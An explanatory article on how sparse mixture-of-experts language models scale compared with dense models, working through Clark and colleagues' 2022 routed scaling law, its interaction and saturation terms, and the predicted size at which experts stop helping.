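# Scaling of sparse expert models compared with dense models

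## How sparse expert models work and how their size is measured

A sparse expert model, also known as a mixture of experts (MoE), is a neural network in which some layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each piece of input. Nearly all the large ones are transformers, the standard design for language models, which predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In an ordinary dense transformer, every token passes through every parameter, the numbers that training adjusts, so doubling the parameters roughly doubles the computation needed to run the model. In a sparse model, the number of parameters can grow faster than the computation because each token uses only some of them. According to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, the French company Mistral's newest model has one trillion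 parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. JetBrains' *Introducing Mellum2* describes a smaller model with 12 billion parameters, of which 2.5 billion are active per token.

The idle parameters take up memory but need hardly any arithmetic. In *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022) fitted a law with an interaction term that makes the improvement from these parameters shrink as the active part grows. Researchers have since disputed how large the improvement is and whether it shrinks. Settling the dispute requires defining "size" and "improvement" carefully.

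### One token in an expert layer

Conditional computation means running only part of a network on each input, with the input determining which part. Sparse expert models do this in the transformer's feed-forward layers. A feed-forward layer takes the list of d numbers that represents a token, expands it to a longer list of d_ff numbers (usually 4d), applies a simple nonlinear function and shrinks the result back to d. These layers are the natural place to reduce computation because they hold most of a transformer's parameters and use most of its compute (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*). An expert layer replaces the single feed-forward network with E such networks, called experts, and a router, a small component that picks K experts for each token.

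Suppose a layer has four experts and K is 2. The router multiplies the token's d numbers by a small matrix to get one score per expert, say 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0. The layer runs only the two experts with the highest scores. A softmax function, which turns scores into positive weights that sum to one, gives the four experts weights of 0.64, 0.23, 0.10 and 0.03, and the layer's output is 0.64 times the first expert's output plus 0.23 times the second's. Some designs rescale the two remaining weights so that they sum to one. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) give the general rule in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* as y = Σ g_i(h) · E_i(h), where h is the token's list of numbers, g_i(h) and E_i(h) are the weight and output of expert i, and the sum runs over the top K experts.

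The weights also make it possible to train the router. A tiny change in a score usually doesn't change which K experts are chosen, so the choice itself gives training no signal. But because the weights multiply the experts' outputs, the scores affect the prediction smoothly, and training can adjust them. Clark and colleagues note that this tunes the multiplier rather than the choice, but it works well enough in practice.

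Without some correction, a router can send most tokens to a handful of experts, leaving the rest barely trained. Most designs therefore add a penalty to the training loss when tokens are spread unevenly. Clark and colleagues instead reassigned tokens with an approximate matching algorithm so that all experts received about equal shares. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) add a separate bias to each expert's score before the top-K choice and update it during training.

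### What doubling the experts costs

By the counts in Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a feed-forward layer has 2 × d × d_ff parameters, and each one requires two floating-point operations (FLOPs) per token, one multiplication and one addition, when the model makes a prediction. Suppose d = 1,024, d_ff = 4,096 and K = 1, and the router has d × E weights.

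| Layer | Stored parameters | Parameters one token uses | FLOPs per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 8.39 million | 8.39 million | 16.78 million |
| 8 experts | 67.1 million | 8.40 million | 16.79 million |
| 16 experts | 134.2 million | 8.40 million | 16.81 million |
| 512 experts | 4,295 million | 8.91 million | 17.83 million |

Going from 8 to 16 experts doubles the layer's parameters and raises its compute by 0.1%. The whole model slightly less than doubles in size because the attention layers, which move information between tokens, don't grow. Including attention's 4.2 million parameters, this block grows by a factor of 1.94.

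The router adds 6% to the layer's compute at 512 experts, and a larger share when the experts are small. In one test by Krajewski and colleagues, experts an eighth of the usual width worked best, and at a sixteenth the added routing time outweighed the gain.

### Active parameters, total parameters and sparsity

Active parameters (N in the notation of Clark and colleagues) are the parameters used to process one token, and total parameters (P) are all the parameters stored. The total-to-active ratio, P/N, is about 20 for Mistral's model and about 5 for Mellum2. Forecasters tend to describe a ratio of 8 as "8x sparsity".

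Researchers more often define sparsity as a fraction. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, use the share of inactive experts, (E − K)/E, while Sarkar and colleagues use the share of inactive parameters, 1 − N/P. Jha and colleagues use a ratio, the number of experts divided by the number in use. For the 16-expert block above, these three measures are 0.94, 0.91 and 16, and the ratio of total to active parameters is 11.

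Those figures are close, but in small models the gap can be wide. One model trained by Jha and colleagues uses 4 of its 32 experts, a sparsity of 8 by expert count, but 80 million of its 158 million parameters are active, a ratio of about 2. The gap is smaller in larger models. Ling-mini-beta, which Tian, Chen and colleagues built to test their own scaling law in *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), activates 3.1% of its experts and 4.9% of its parameters (0.85 billion of 17.5 billion).

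Granularity measures how finely a layer is divided into experts. Halving the width of every expert while doubling both E and K leaves the layer's total and active parameters unchanged, apart from the router, but gives each token many more possible combinations of experts. Krajewski and colleagues define granularity as d_ff/d_expert, where d_expert is the width of one expert. With the usual d_ff of 4d, this equals 4d/d_expert. Tian and colleagues use 2d/d_expert, so an expert of width d/2 has a granularity of 8 in the first paper and 4 in the second, and comparing their results requires converting by a factor of two. Jha and colleagues invert the first ratio to d_expert/d_ff, which gives the same expert a granularity of 1/8.

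The symbols S and G mean different things in different papers. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) adds further meanings, partly because its models include shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router.

| Symbol | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| N | Active parameters (Clark and colleagues); total parameters (Krajewski and colleagues, Abnar and colleagues, Tian and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues) |
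| c | Coefficient of the interaction term (Clark and colleagues); the lowest reachable loss (Krajewski and colleagues) |
| S | Share of inactive experts (Abnar and colleagues); share of inactive parameters (Sarkar and colleagues); shared experts as a share of active ones (Tian and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues); number of training steps (Kaplan and colleagues) |
| E | Number of experts (Clark and colleagues); parameters in the expert layer divided by those in an ordinary feed-forward layer (Krajewski and colleagues) |
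| G | 4d/d_expert (Krajewski and colleagues); 2d/d_expert (Tian and colleagues); number of active experts (Zhao and colleagues) |

The two meanings of N cause the most confusion, because "the benefit falls as N grows" means something different depending on whether N includes the idle experts.

### Two laws for dense models

Research on sparse models takes its formulas from research on dense models. These formulas all predict the pretraining loss, which is the model's average error in predicting the next token, so lower is better.

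Kaplan and colleagues trained dense transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that, with plenty of data and training close to convergence, the loss follows a power of the parameter count N, L = (N_c/N)^0.076, where N_c is a fitted constant. Each doubling of parameters lowers the loss by a fraction of 1 − 2^(−exponent), which is 5.1% here. Clark and colleagues estimated an exponent of 0.078 from their own dense models, or 5.3% per doubling. With exponents this small, a tenfold increase in parameters lowers the loss by only about 16%, so a fairly slight change in the exponent matters a lot when extrapolating across several orders of magnitude.

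In the Kaplan law the amount of training data does not appear. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put it in. They trained over 400 dense models on between 5 and 500 billion tokens and fitted

L = a/N^α + b/D^β + e

where D is the number of training tokens. The first term is the penalty for a model of limited size and the second the penalty for limited training. The constant e (Hoffmann and colleagues write it as E, yet another use of that letter) is the floor, the loss that would remain for a perfect model because text is partly unpredictable.

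Their published exponents are 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data, with a floor of 1.69. These constants are somewhat doubtful. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from a plot in the original paper and found that the fitting software had stopped too early. They also found that rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 alone inflates the data term by about 13%. Their refit has exponents of 0.348 for size and 0.366 for data, with a floor of 1.817.

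Each exponent in this law applies only to its own term, not to the whole loss. With the refitted constants, doubling N always cuts the size term by 21%. This lowers the total loss by 3.0% for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, but by only 0.8% for a model a hundred times larger trained on a hundred times as many tokens, because most of the remaining loss is the floor. The percentage gain per doubling therefore shrinks with scale even when the architecture stays the same, which makes it hard to compare directly with an exponent from the Kaplan law.

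Training compute C is about 6ND FLOPs, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Making a prediction takes about 2N FLOPs per token, and the backward pass that computes the parameter updates takes about twice that. Hoffmann and colleagues checked this estimate against a more detailed count, and the two agreed to within 10%. The same formula holds for sparse models if N counts only the active parameters.

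A model is compute-optimal if its size and number of training tokens give the lowest loss for its training compute. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at about the same rate, so a model trained with four times the compute should have twice the parameters and twice the tokens. They tested this by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much compute as DeepMind had used for its earlier Gopher (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens). Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0%.

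The resulting rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues' refit supports it, but the constants Hoffmann and colleagues published imply about 70. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) counted the original models' parameters in three ways, which differed by up to 15.2%, and got about 20 each time. However, the rule only minimises training loss for a fixed training budget. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), developers often train a small model far past 20 tokens per parameter because it will be cheap to run afterwards.

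### Three kinds of comparison

Any statement that experts help a large model less than a small one depends on what the experimenter held constant.

In a fixed-token comparison, every model trains on the same number of tokens, whatever its size. Clark and colleagues trained each of their models on 130 billion tokens. A sparse and a dense model with equal active parameters then need about the same compute to train, so the two can be compared cleanly at any one size. Comparisons across sizes are less clean because larger models get fewer tokens per parameter. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, calls a model capacity-limited if it is too small for its data and data-limited if its extra parameters are undertrained.

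Comparisons can instead fix the training compute and use the best split between model size and training tokens for each architecture. Tian and colleagues found that, at any given compute budget, the best sparse model does less computation per token than the best dense model and trains on more tokens.

A toy calculation shows how much the two methods can differ. Suppose that experts cut the size term a/N^α by 20% at every scale and leave the other terms unchanged, with constants from Besiroglu and colleagues. If every model trains on 130 billion tokens, experts remove 13% of the loss above the floor for a model with 1 billion active parameters, but only 6% for one with 100 billion. If every model gets 20 tokens per active parameter, they remove about 10% at both sizes. The 20% is made up, so this is not evidence about real models, but it shows that whether larger models gain less from experts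 can depend on the comparison. Hoffmann and colleagues raised the same worry about the 2022 result, writing that a fixed token count was "potentially underestimating the improvements of branching".

The remaining option is to fix total parameters, which is the relevant comparison when memory is the limit. Raising sparsity then shrinks the active part of the model, so it does less computation per token and trains on more tokens for the same compute. Abnar and colleagues found that, at equal training compute, sparser models reached lower loss at every budget they tried when total parameters could grow, with no sign of the advantage fading. When total parameters were fixed, the best sparsity was often an intermediate value, and it fell as the training budget rose.

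## The 2022 experiment and the penalty it fitted

The 2022 law comes from a comparison of models trained on the same number of tokens. Clark and colleagues trained 168 transformers for 250,000 steps each, with 256 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step. Each model therefore saw 131 billion tokens, which they round to 130 billion. Six models were dense. The other 162 covered every combination of six sizes, nine expert counts (the powers of two from 2 to 512) and three methods of choosing experts.

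The model sizes ranged from 16.5 million to 1.31 billion active parameters, which the paper labels 15M and 1.3B. Experts replaced every other feed-forward layer, each expert was as wide as the layer it replaced, and each token went to one expert per layer. Based on the paper's dimensions, the 1.3B model with 512 experts has about 207 billion parameters in total.

The team trained too many models to repeat every run with different random seeds. To check the noise, they trained 130M models with 1, 8 and 256 experts for 100,000 steps, using three seeds for each. After an unsettled early period, the losses differed between seeds by no more than 0.01. During the project they treated differences below 0.02 as insignificant.

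### Three ways to choose an expert

S-BASE is the usual learned router with a matching step that evens out the experts' shares of tokens. This step uses the Sinkhorn algorithm and adds 1% to 3% to the computation needed to run the whole model.

RL-R trains the router by reinforcement learning. The router's choice of expert is the action, and the reward rises with the probability the model gives the correct next token. A small extra network estimates the expected reward, and training makes a choice more likely when its reward exceeds that estimate.

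HASH involves no learning. Every token in the vocabulary has an ID number, and the remainder after dividing it by E determines the expert. With eight experts, token 1,003 always goes to expert 3, regardless of the sentence around it. Common words make the load uneven, and the unevenness grows with the number of experts. During training, all three methods limited each expert to twice its average share of tokens, and any excess tokens skipped the layer.

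S-BASE reached the lowest loss at every size, followed by RL-R and HASH, though RL-R came close to S-BASE at the small sizes. The methods have little in common, so a pattern shared by all three is unlikely to be a quirk of one router.

### Separate power laws for size and experts

Clark and colleagues built their law in steps. They checked each step by leaving one model out of the fit, predicting its loss and repeating this for the others. They started from the dense law of Kaplan and colleagues, a straight line on a logarithmic scale: log L = d − a·log N. The slope a is 0.078, the exponent from Clark and colleagues' own dense models. All logarithms are base 10.

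At a fixed size, the loss also falls roughly in a straight line as experts increase, by b in log L for every tenfold increase in E. A layer with one expert is just a dense layer, so the two lines have to agree at E = 1. Together they give

log L = d − a·log N − b·log E

When the team fitted b separately at each model size, it fell steadily as the models grew, for all three methods. Doubling the experts therefore cut the loss by a smaller percentage in larger models. This formula uses the same b at every size, which makes large models with many experts look better than they are. Some of its predicted losses were off by more than 0.2. For scale, the fitted dense law puts the loss of the 1.3B model at about 2.25.

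The table gives the held-out errors for this formula and its successors, as root-mean-square errors in log L.

| Formula | S-BASE | RL-R | HASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate power laws in N and E | 0.0080 | 0.0090 | 0.0090 |
| With the interaction term | 0.0060 | 0.0057 | 0.0060 |
| With the interaction term and a saturating E | 0.0058 | 0.0056 | 0.0056 |
| A separate line in E for each size | 0.0046 | 0.0029 | 0.0019 |

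If these errors are in base-10 logarithms, like the law itself, 0.0080 is a typical miss of about 1.9% of the loss, and 0.0058 is about 1.3%. The fit in the bottom row gives every size its own slope and starting point, so its error is roughly the lowest any joint formula could reach.

### The interaction term

The fitted values of b fall in a nearly straight line against log N. The simplest formula with that property adds one term:

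log L = d − a·log N − b·log E + c·log N·log E

The slope in E is now b − c·log N, so each tenfold increase in active parameters lowers it by c. Adding this one coefficient cut the held-out error by a quarter for S-BASE and by about a third for the other two methods, which is the main statistical evidence for the penalty.

The penalty, c·log E·log N, is a term in the formula for the logarithm of the loss. It uses the product of the two logarithms because the logarithm of E·N would equal log E + log N, which would only change a and b and leave the benefit of experts the same at every size. The penalty multiplies the loss itself by N^(c·log E), or equivalently by E^(c·log N).

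With b = 0.092 and c = 0.008, the b term alone would multiply the loss of S-BASE with 64 experts by 0.68 at any size. The penalty multiplies the loss by 1.26 for a model with 10 million active parameters and by 1.35 for one with a billion. The resulting loss is 14% lower than the dense model's at 10 million and 8% lower at a billion.

The formula is symmetric, so the same term also reduces the benefit of extra active parameters when there are many experts. The slope in N is a − c·log E. In the S-BASE fits at fixed expert counts, this slope fell from 0.077 with 4 experts to 0.060 with 512. Doubling the active parameters cuts the loss by 5.3% in a dense model but by 4.1% in a model with 512 experts.

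Several details make the coefficients easy to misread:

- Clark and colleagues print a and b as negative numbers in some tables and as positive numbers in others. With the minus signs written out, as in the formula above, a, b, c and d are all positive. One rearrangement in the paper, which Krajewski and colleagues reprinted, raises 1/E to the power b + c·log N. Putting the positive coefficients into that version makes experts help large models more, the opposite of what the team measured.
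- The value of b means little alone, because it is the slope for a model with one parameter, where log N is zero. If N counted millions of parameters, b would drop from 0.092 to 0.044 and c would stay the same.
- The value of c depends on the base of the logarithm. In natural logarithms, which several later papers use, 0.008 becomes about 0.0035.
- Three decimal places are barely enough for c. The paper gives the S-BASE fit twice, once with b = 0.088 and c = 0.007 and once with b = 0.092 and c = 0.008. At 1.3B the first pair gives an expert slope of 0.024 and the second gives 0.019, which is the slope the team measured.

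The same form is still in use. Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, rewrote the 2022 formula so that the exponent on active parameters depends on the number of experts. Their own fit adds a floor and a term for training data, and in it that exponent falls from 0.182 for a dense model to 0.156 with 32 experts. Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, also let the exponent vary with the logarithm of the number of experts, for models trained on up to 200 languages.

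### Saturation in the number of experts

A straight line in log E fits less well at the ends of the range. With only a few experts, fixed overheads such as the load-balancing penalty can cancel part of the gain. With hundreds, routing can become harder to train. Clark and colleagues therefore replaced E with a transformed count, Ê, which has a lower and an upper limit:

1/Ê = 1/(E − 1 + (1/E_start − 1/E_max)^−1) + 1/E_max

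When E is 1, Ê equals E_start, and as E grows without limit, Ê approaches E_max. The law keeps its form, with Ê in place of E, and now has six coefficients.

| Method | a | b | c | d | E_start | E_max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-BASE | 0.082 | 0.108 | 0.009 | 1.104 | 1.85 | 314 |
| RL-R | 0.083 | 0.126 | 0.012 | 1.111 | 1.88 | 470 |
| HASH | 0.087 | 0.136 | 0.012 | 1.157 | 4.18 | 478 |

A dense model enters this version with Ê equal to E_start, so its slope is a − c·log E_start, not the value in the a column. This slope is 0.080 for all three methods, as expected, because they share the same dense models. The match also confirms that the logarithms are base 10 and that c has the opposite sign to a and b.

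For S-BASE, going from 8 to 16 experts raises log Ê by 89% of what a full doubling would. The figure falls to 77% from 64 to 128 experts and 46% from 256 to 512. HASH starts slowest because its E_start is high. Going from one expert to two gives it only 30% of a full doubling, compared with 62% for S-BASE. The team recommended 64 or 128 experts, and Krajewski and colleagues followed that advice when they fixed their main experiments at 64 times the usual feed-forward parameters.

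Saturation reduced the held-out errors only slightly, from 0.0060 to 0.0058 for S-BASE, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the interaction term, though the raw losses bend visibly at both ends. Saturation matters more for extrapolation, because without the limit on Ê the law would predict unlimited gains from adding experts.

### What one doubling buys

The slopes measured at each size don't depend on the exact form of the interaction or on rounding in c, so they are the best basis for comparing experts with ordinary growth. The table lists them with the percentage by which each doubling of experts cuts the loss.

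| Active parameters | S-BASE | RL-R | HASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15M | 0.035 (2.4%) | 0.033 (2.3%) | 0.031 (2.1%) |
| 25M | 0.031 (2.1%) | 0.031 (2.1%) | 0.029 (2.0%) |
| 130M | 0.029 (2.0%) | 0.027 (1.9%) | 0.025 (1.7%) |
| 370M | 0.024 (1.6%) | 0.022 (1.5%) | 0.021 (1.4%) |
| 1.3B | 0.019 (1.3%) | 0.016 (1.1%) | 0.015 (1.0%) |

Doubling a dense model's parameters cuts the loss by 5.3% but doubles the compute per token. Doubling the number of experts adds almost no compute, but for S-BASE it cuts the loss by only 2.4% when the base model has 15M parameters and 1.3% when it has 1.3B.

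Matching the gain from doubling a dense model takes about 4.7 times as many experts at 15M parameters and about 17 times as many at 1.3B. These figures use the average slope across the whole range of expert counts, so they underestimate the increase needed for a model that already has hundreds of experts. They also leave out the memory the extra experts occupy.

The slopes fall by roughly half between the smallest and largest models for every method. The decline is just as clear for HASH, which has no router to train, so difficulty in learning which expert to pick can't be the whole cause.

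Doubling the number of experts at 1.3B lowers loss by about 0.03, not far above the team's 0.02 threshold for a real difference. The evidence that this benefit declines with model size is much stronger than that margin suggests, because each slope is fitted to models with up to 512 experts and the pattern repeats across three methods. The exact rate of decline is less certain because it is estimated from sizes that differ by a factor of 79, and small changes in the rate greatly change predictions far outside that range.

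The benefit of experts shrank as models grew, but every sparse model in the main set of runs still had a lower loss than the dense model of the same active size, according to the paper. In a talk about the work, Clark and colleagues said that "the decrease in effectiveness is very slow" and recommended experts for the model sizes they had explored. The law implies a cutoff size, far beyond the largest model in the fit, at which the expert slope reaches zero.

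### Restating the law in compute and total parameters

The coefficients apply to one architecture, which sends each token to one expert and uses experts in half of the feed-forward layers. To cover other designs, Clark and colleagues replaced N with F, the compute needed to process a token, and E with the ratio P/F, where P is total parameters. The formula otherwise stays the same, with an interaction term between log F and the logarithm of the saturating form of P/F.

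Since F is about 2N, P/F is half the total-to-active ratio. A dense model therefore has a P/F of 1/2, so the team moved the starting point of the saturation formula from 1 to 1/2.

They tested the change with S-BASE models of 15M, 370M and 870M active parameters and 8, 64 or 256 experts. One set varied the number of experts each token used (1, 2 or 4), and another varied the share of feed-forward layers that experts replaced (a quarter, half or all). The lines of equal loss differed between designs on a chart of N against E but nearly coincided on a chart of F against P/F. Models with experts in only a quarter of the layers deviated slightly. The team suspected this was because the first expert layer performs poorly and has more effect when there are few expert layers.

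Within this family of models, compute per token and total parameters were enough to predict the loss. Using several experts per token always lowered the loss for a given number of training steps, but it took more compute. One expert per token was always among the best choices for a given amount of compute, and halving the number of experts per token made the models run almost twice as fast.

The restated law applies most directly to forecasts, because forecasters usually know or guess a total-to-active ratio rather than an expert count. The two can differ widely. In the 1.3B architecture, half of the feed-forward layers and all of the attention layers stay dense, so 512 experts give a ratio of about 158, and a ratio of 8 corresponds to about 24 experts. Using 8 as E in the original law would therefore understate the predicted benefit.

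Every expert in the tests was as wide as an ordinary feed-forward layer, so the results give no evidence that the law holds for models with many narrow experts, a design that Krajewski and colleagues later studied.

### The paper's own test of training length

All of these coefficients describe models trained on 130 billion tokens. Clark and colleagues stress this and ran a small test with other amounts. They trained extra 15M HASH models with 1, 64, 128 and 512 experts, some for 75,000 steps (39 billion tokens) and some for a million steps (524 billion tokens).

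Training on four times as many tokens as the standard run lowered the loss by 0.05 for the model without experts and by 0.07 for the model with 512. Even the smallest dense model in the study could still improve after 130 billion tokens, and the model with 512 experts had more room to improve.

The law gives a rough estimate of how much this matters. It predicts standard losses of about 3.1 for the dense 15M model and 2.6 for the one with 512 HASH experts. Subtracting 0.05 from the first and 0.07 from the second raises the expert slope by about 0.002. The slope drops by 0.016 between 15M and 1.3B, so an effect this small at every size would not cancel the decline.

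There is little reason to expect longer training to help models of every size equally. In the standard run, the 15M model had already seen about 7,900 tokens per active parameter, while the 1.3B model had seen about 100, so extra tokens could easily help the larger model more. The team did not repeat the test at any other size, so it shows that b depends on training length but gives no information about c. Krajewski and colleagues made the fixed token count a main objection to the 2022 result.

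The team also found that the expert slope depends on more than the token count. Their learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, fell gradually over the planned length of a run. Models that had seen the same number of tokens but were at different points in that schedule had different expert slopes.

Clark and colleagues released the losses at every 10,000 steps but fitted the law only to the final ones. A refit to the intermediate losses would mix the effect of fewer tokens with the effect of a learning rate that had not yet come down. Dag and colleagues later avoided this problem by branching each run at several training lengths and lowering the learning rate separately at the end of every branch.

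## The predicted size limit on the benefit of experts

The 2022 law predicts a loss, which is hard to interpret alone. It is more useful to know the size of the dense model that would reach the same loss, which Clark and colleagues call the effective parameter count. This count shows how much the experts help at each scale, and it can be used to find the cutoff size above which the law predicts no benefit from them.

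### Converting experts into dense parameters

The simpler version of the law, without saturation, is log L = d − a·log N − b·log E + c·log N·log E. For a dense model with M parameters it reduces to log L = d − a·log M. Setting the two losses equal and solving for M gives

log M = log N + (b − c·log N)·log E / a

or, without logarithms, M = N·E^((b − c·log N)/a). The exponent is the expert slope at size N divided by the slope for ordinary dense growth.

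The paper calculates that a model with 110 million active parameters and 32 experts has an effective size of 370 million. The simplified S-BASE coefficients (a = 0.081, b = 0.092, c = 0.008) give nearly the same result. The logarithm of 110 million is 8.04, so the expert slope is 0.092 − 0.008 × 8.04 = 0.028. Dividing by 0.081 gives an exponent of 0.34, and 32 to that power is about 3.3. The effective size is therefore about 360 million, and rounding the coefficients to three decimals easily explains the difference.

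The same coefficients show how the value of 64 experts falls as the active part grows.

| Active parameters | Multiplier from 64 experts | Effective size | Loss compared with a dense model of the same active size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10M | 6.3 | 63M | 13.9% lower |
| 110M | 4.1 | 455M | 10.9% lower |
| 1B | 2.8 | 2.8B | 8.0% lower |
| 10B | 1.9 | 18.5B | 4.9% lower |
| 100B | 1.2 | 123B | 1.6% lower |

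Each tenfold increase in active parameters reduces the multiplier by about a third. Since every model in the study trained on the same number of tokens, the multiplier is also roughly the factor by which sparse models reduce training compute. For example, a dense model with 455 million parameters needs about 4.1 times the compute of a sparse model with 110 million active parameters to reach the same loss.

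The multipliers look large compared with the differences in loss because loss falls slowly as dense models grow. With a = 0.081, lowering the loss by 1% takes about 13% more dense parameters. Small errors in measured or predicted loss therefore become much larger errors in effective size.

With saturation, the formula becomes

log M = log N + (b − c·log N)·log(Ê/E_start) / (a − c·log E_start)

This gives an equivalent dense size of about 380 million parameters for the 110-million example. For the largest model in the main experiment, which has 1.3 billion active parameters, 512 experts and about 207 billion parameters in total, it gives about 6 billion. By this law, a sparse model's total parameter count is a poor predictor of its equivalent dense size.

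The effective size also depends on the text used to measure the loss. The 110-million model with 32 experts has an effective size of 370 million dense parameters on the team's validation set, 284 million on LAMBADA (a test of predicting the last word of a passage), and 535 million on The Pile (a large mixed text collection).

### Where the benefit reaches zero

The experts are worth something only while the slope b − c·log N is positive. It reaches zero when

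log N = b/c

so the cutoff size is 10^(b/c). At that size the number of experts makes no difference to the predicted loss. The formula has the same solution with saturation, because Ê only changes how far along the slope a model sits. Clark and colleagues put the cutoff at 937 billion active parameters for S-BASE, 85 billion for RL-R and 83 billion for HASH.

Beyond the cutoff the slope changes sign, and the formula predicts that adding experts makes a model worse. With the simplified S-BASE coefficients, a model with 64 experts and a trillion active parameters would perform like a dense model with about 810 billion. Experts are optional, so the team treats the dense model as the best choice there and sets the maximum effective size equal to N.

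### Why the cutoff is also a ceiling

The law has a stranger consequence. Replacing b with c·log N_cutoff and rearranging the simpler formula gives

log M = (1 − w)·log N + w·log N_cutoff, where w = (c/a)·log E

On a logarithmic scale, the effective size is a weighted average of the active size and the cutoff size, with weight w on the cutoff size. Adding experts raises w. With 64 S-BASE experts, w is 0.18, so the effective size is 18% of the logarithmic distance from the active size to the cutoff. An average of two numbers can't exceed the larger one, so as long as w stays below 1, a sparse model smaller than the cutoff can't match a dense model larger than the cutoff. The paper therefore concludes that experts will never produce a model more powerful than a dense model of cutoff size.

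Saturation keeps w below 1. With E_start and E_max included, even an unlimited number of experts gives a w of about 0.25 for S-BASE, 0.36 for RL-R and 0.31 for HASH. An S-BASE model with 1.3 billion active parameters could therefore never outperform a dense model with about 7 billion, and for one with 100 billion active parameters the limit would be about 176 billion. The ceiling itself doesn't depend on the value of E_max, but it exists only because E_max is finite.

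Without saturation, w would keep growing with log E and would pass 1 at about 13 billion S-BASE experts. The effective size could then exceed the cutoff and rise without bound. But the weight on log N would be negative in that range, so shrinking the active part would make the model better. The formula doesn't describe real models there, so it gives no credible reason to think that adding experts could push the effective size past the cutoff.

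### How much the cutoff moves

The cutoff is 10 raised to the power b/c, where b and c are small fitted coefficients, so it is very sensitive to both. With the rounded S-BASE values, b = 0.108 and c = 0.009, the ratio is 12 and the cutoff is 1 trillion. If c were 0.010 the cutoff would be 63 billion, and if c were 0.008 it would be 32 trillion. Changing b by 0.01 moves the cutoff by a factor of about 13. Clark and colleagues also warn that an error in the second decimal place of b shifts the prediction by orders of magnitude.

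Several estimates are possible from the numbers in the paper.

| Basis of the estimate | S-BASE | RL-R | HASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published cutoff | 937B | 85B | 83B |
| Rounded coefficients, with saturation | 1,000B | 32B | 215B |
| Rounded coefficients, without saturation, one printed fit | 3,700B | 32B | 60B |
| Rounded coefficients, without saturation, the other printed fit | 316B | 50B | 215B |
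| Straight line through the expert slopes at five sizes | 440B | 110B | 120B |
| Straight line through the slopes at the two largest sizes | 160B | 39B | 31B |

Rounding alone can explain the gap between the first two rows. For example, HASH coefficients that round to b = 0.136 and c = 0.012 can give a cutoff anywhere from about 70 billion to 740 billion.

The last two rows avoid the fitted coefficients and extrapolate from the slopes measured separately at each model size. They are a useful check because changing b without also changing c would spoil the fit to the models the team trained. The two rows still disagree by a factor of about three to four, and the estimates from the two largest sizes are the lowest in the table for S-BASE and HASH. The slope falls a little faster at the largest sizes than a line through all the sizes implies. Two points are too few to show that the decline is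 speeding up, but they give no sign that it is levelling off.

All of these figures are far outside the range of the data. The published S-BASE cutoff is about 700 times the size of the largest model in the fit, and even the lowest estimate in the table is more than 20 times its size.

The predicted cutoff depends even more on the evaluation text than on the fitting method. The team fitted the simpler formula to the same models' losses on five other text collections. For S-BASE, those coefficients imply a cutoff of about 13 billion parameters on Curation Corpus, about 370 billion on C4, a large web text collection, and hundreds of trillions on The Pile. Rounding makes these figures rough but can't explain a range this wide, so even one set of trained models has no single size at which experts stop helping.

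A blog post, *Scaling Law Studies on Mixture of Experts Training* (2023), objects that the team derived the cutoff only from small models and that the cutoff conflicts with GLaM, a sparse model that expands a 64-billion-parameter base to 1.2 trillion parameters and outperforms comparable dense models. The first objection is sound, but GLaM is weaker evidence against the cutoff because its base is smaller than all three published cutoffs and it trained on 1.6 trillion tokens, about 12 times as many as the models used to fit the law.

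### The 7B run

Clark and colleagues did test one larger model. They trained an RL-R model with about 7 billion active parameters and 64 experts, more than five times the size of anything in the main experiment, and compared it with a dense model of the same active size. The sparse model was clearly better. The paper reports this result as an anecdote, because the training setup differed in several ways:

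- Each step used 1,024 sequences instead of 256, and the run lasted 100,000 steps instead of 250,000.
- The reinforcement-learning part of the router's training had ten times its usual weight, and the penalty for uneven loads had a tenth of its usual weight. RL-R is very sensitive to the load penalty.
- The team compared losses after 100 billion tokens, not 130 billion. With the usual 2,048 tokens per sequence, that is only about halfway through the run, when the learning rate would still have been fairly high.

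These differences rule out an exact comparison with the law, but the run still helps show how low the cutoff could be. The team chose to check RL-R's cutoff, and noted that lowering b by just 0.01 would put it at 9 billion, barely above the size of this model. With a cutoff of 9 billion, the law would predict that 64 experts lower the loss by only about 0.01, less than the 0.02 the team treated as a real difference. With the published cutoff of 85 billion, the predicted gap is about 0.08. A clear win for the sparse model fits the published cutoff much better.

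The run provides much less evidence about how high the cutoff could be, because a model of 7 billion active parameters would benefit from experts whether the cutoff were 85 billion, 900 billion or nonexistent. It was also a single run with one kind of router, and RL-R has one of the two lowest published cutoffs. The team concluded that its coefficients were unlikely to overstate the benefit of experts by much, and asked others to test larger models.

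### What the authors recommended

The paper is much more favourable to sparse models than the cutoff suggests. Clark and colleagues recommended experts at every size they had tested, up to 1.3 billion active parameters, and advised replacing between half and all of the feed-forward layers. They suggested S-BASE as the default router because RL-R sometimes matched it but was less robust. Their conclusion describes experts as beneficial up to more than 900 billion active parameters, but that figure applies only to S-BASE.

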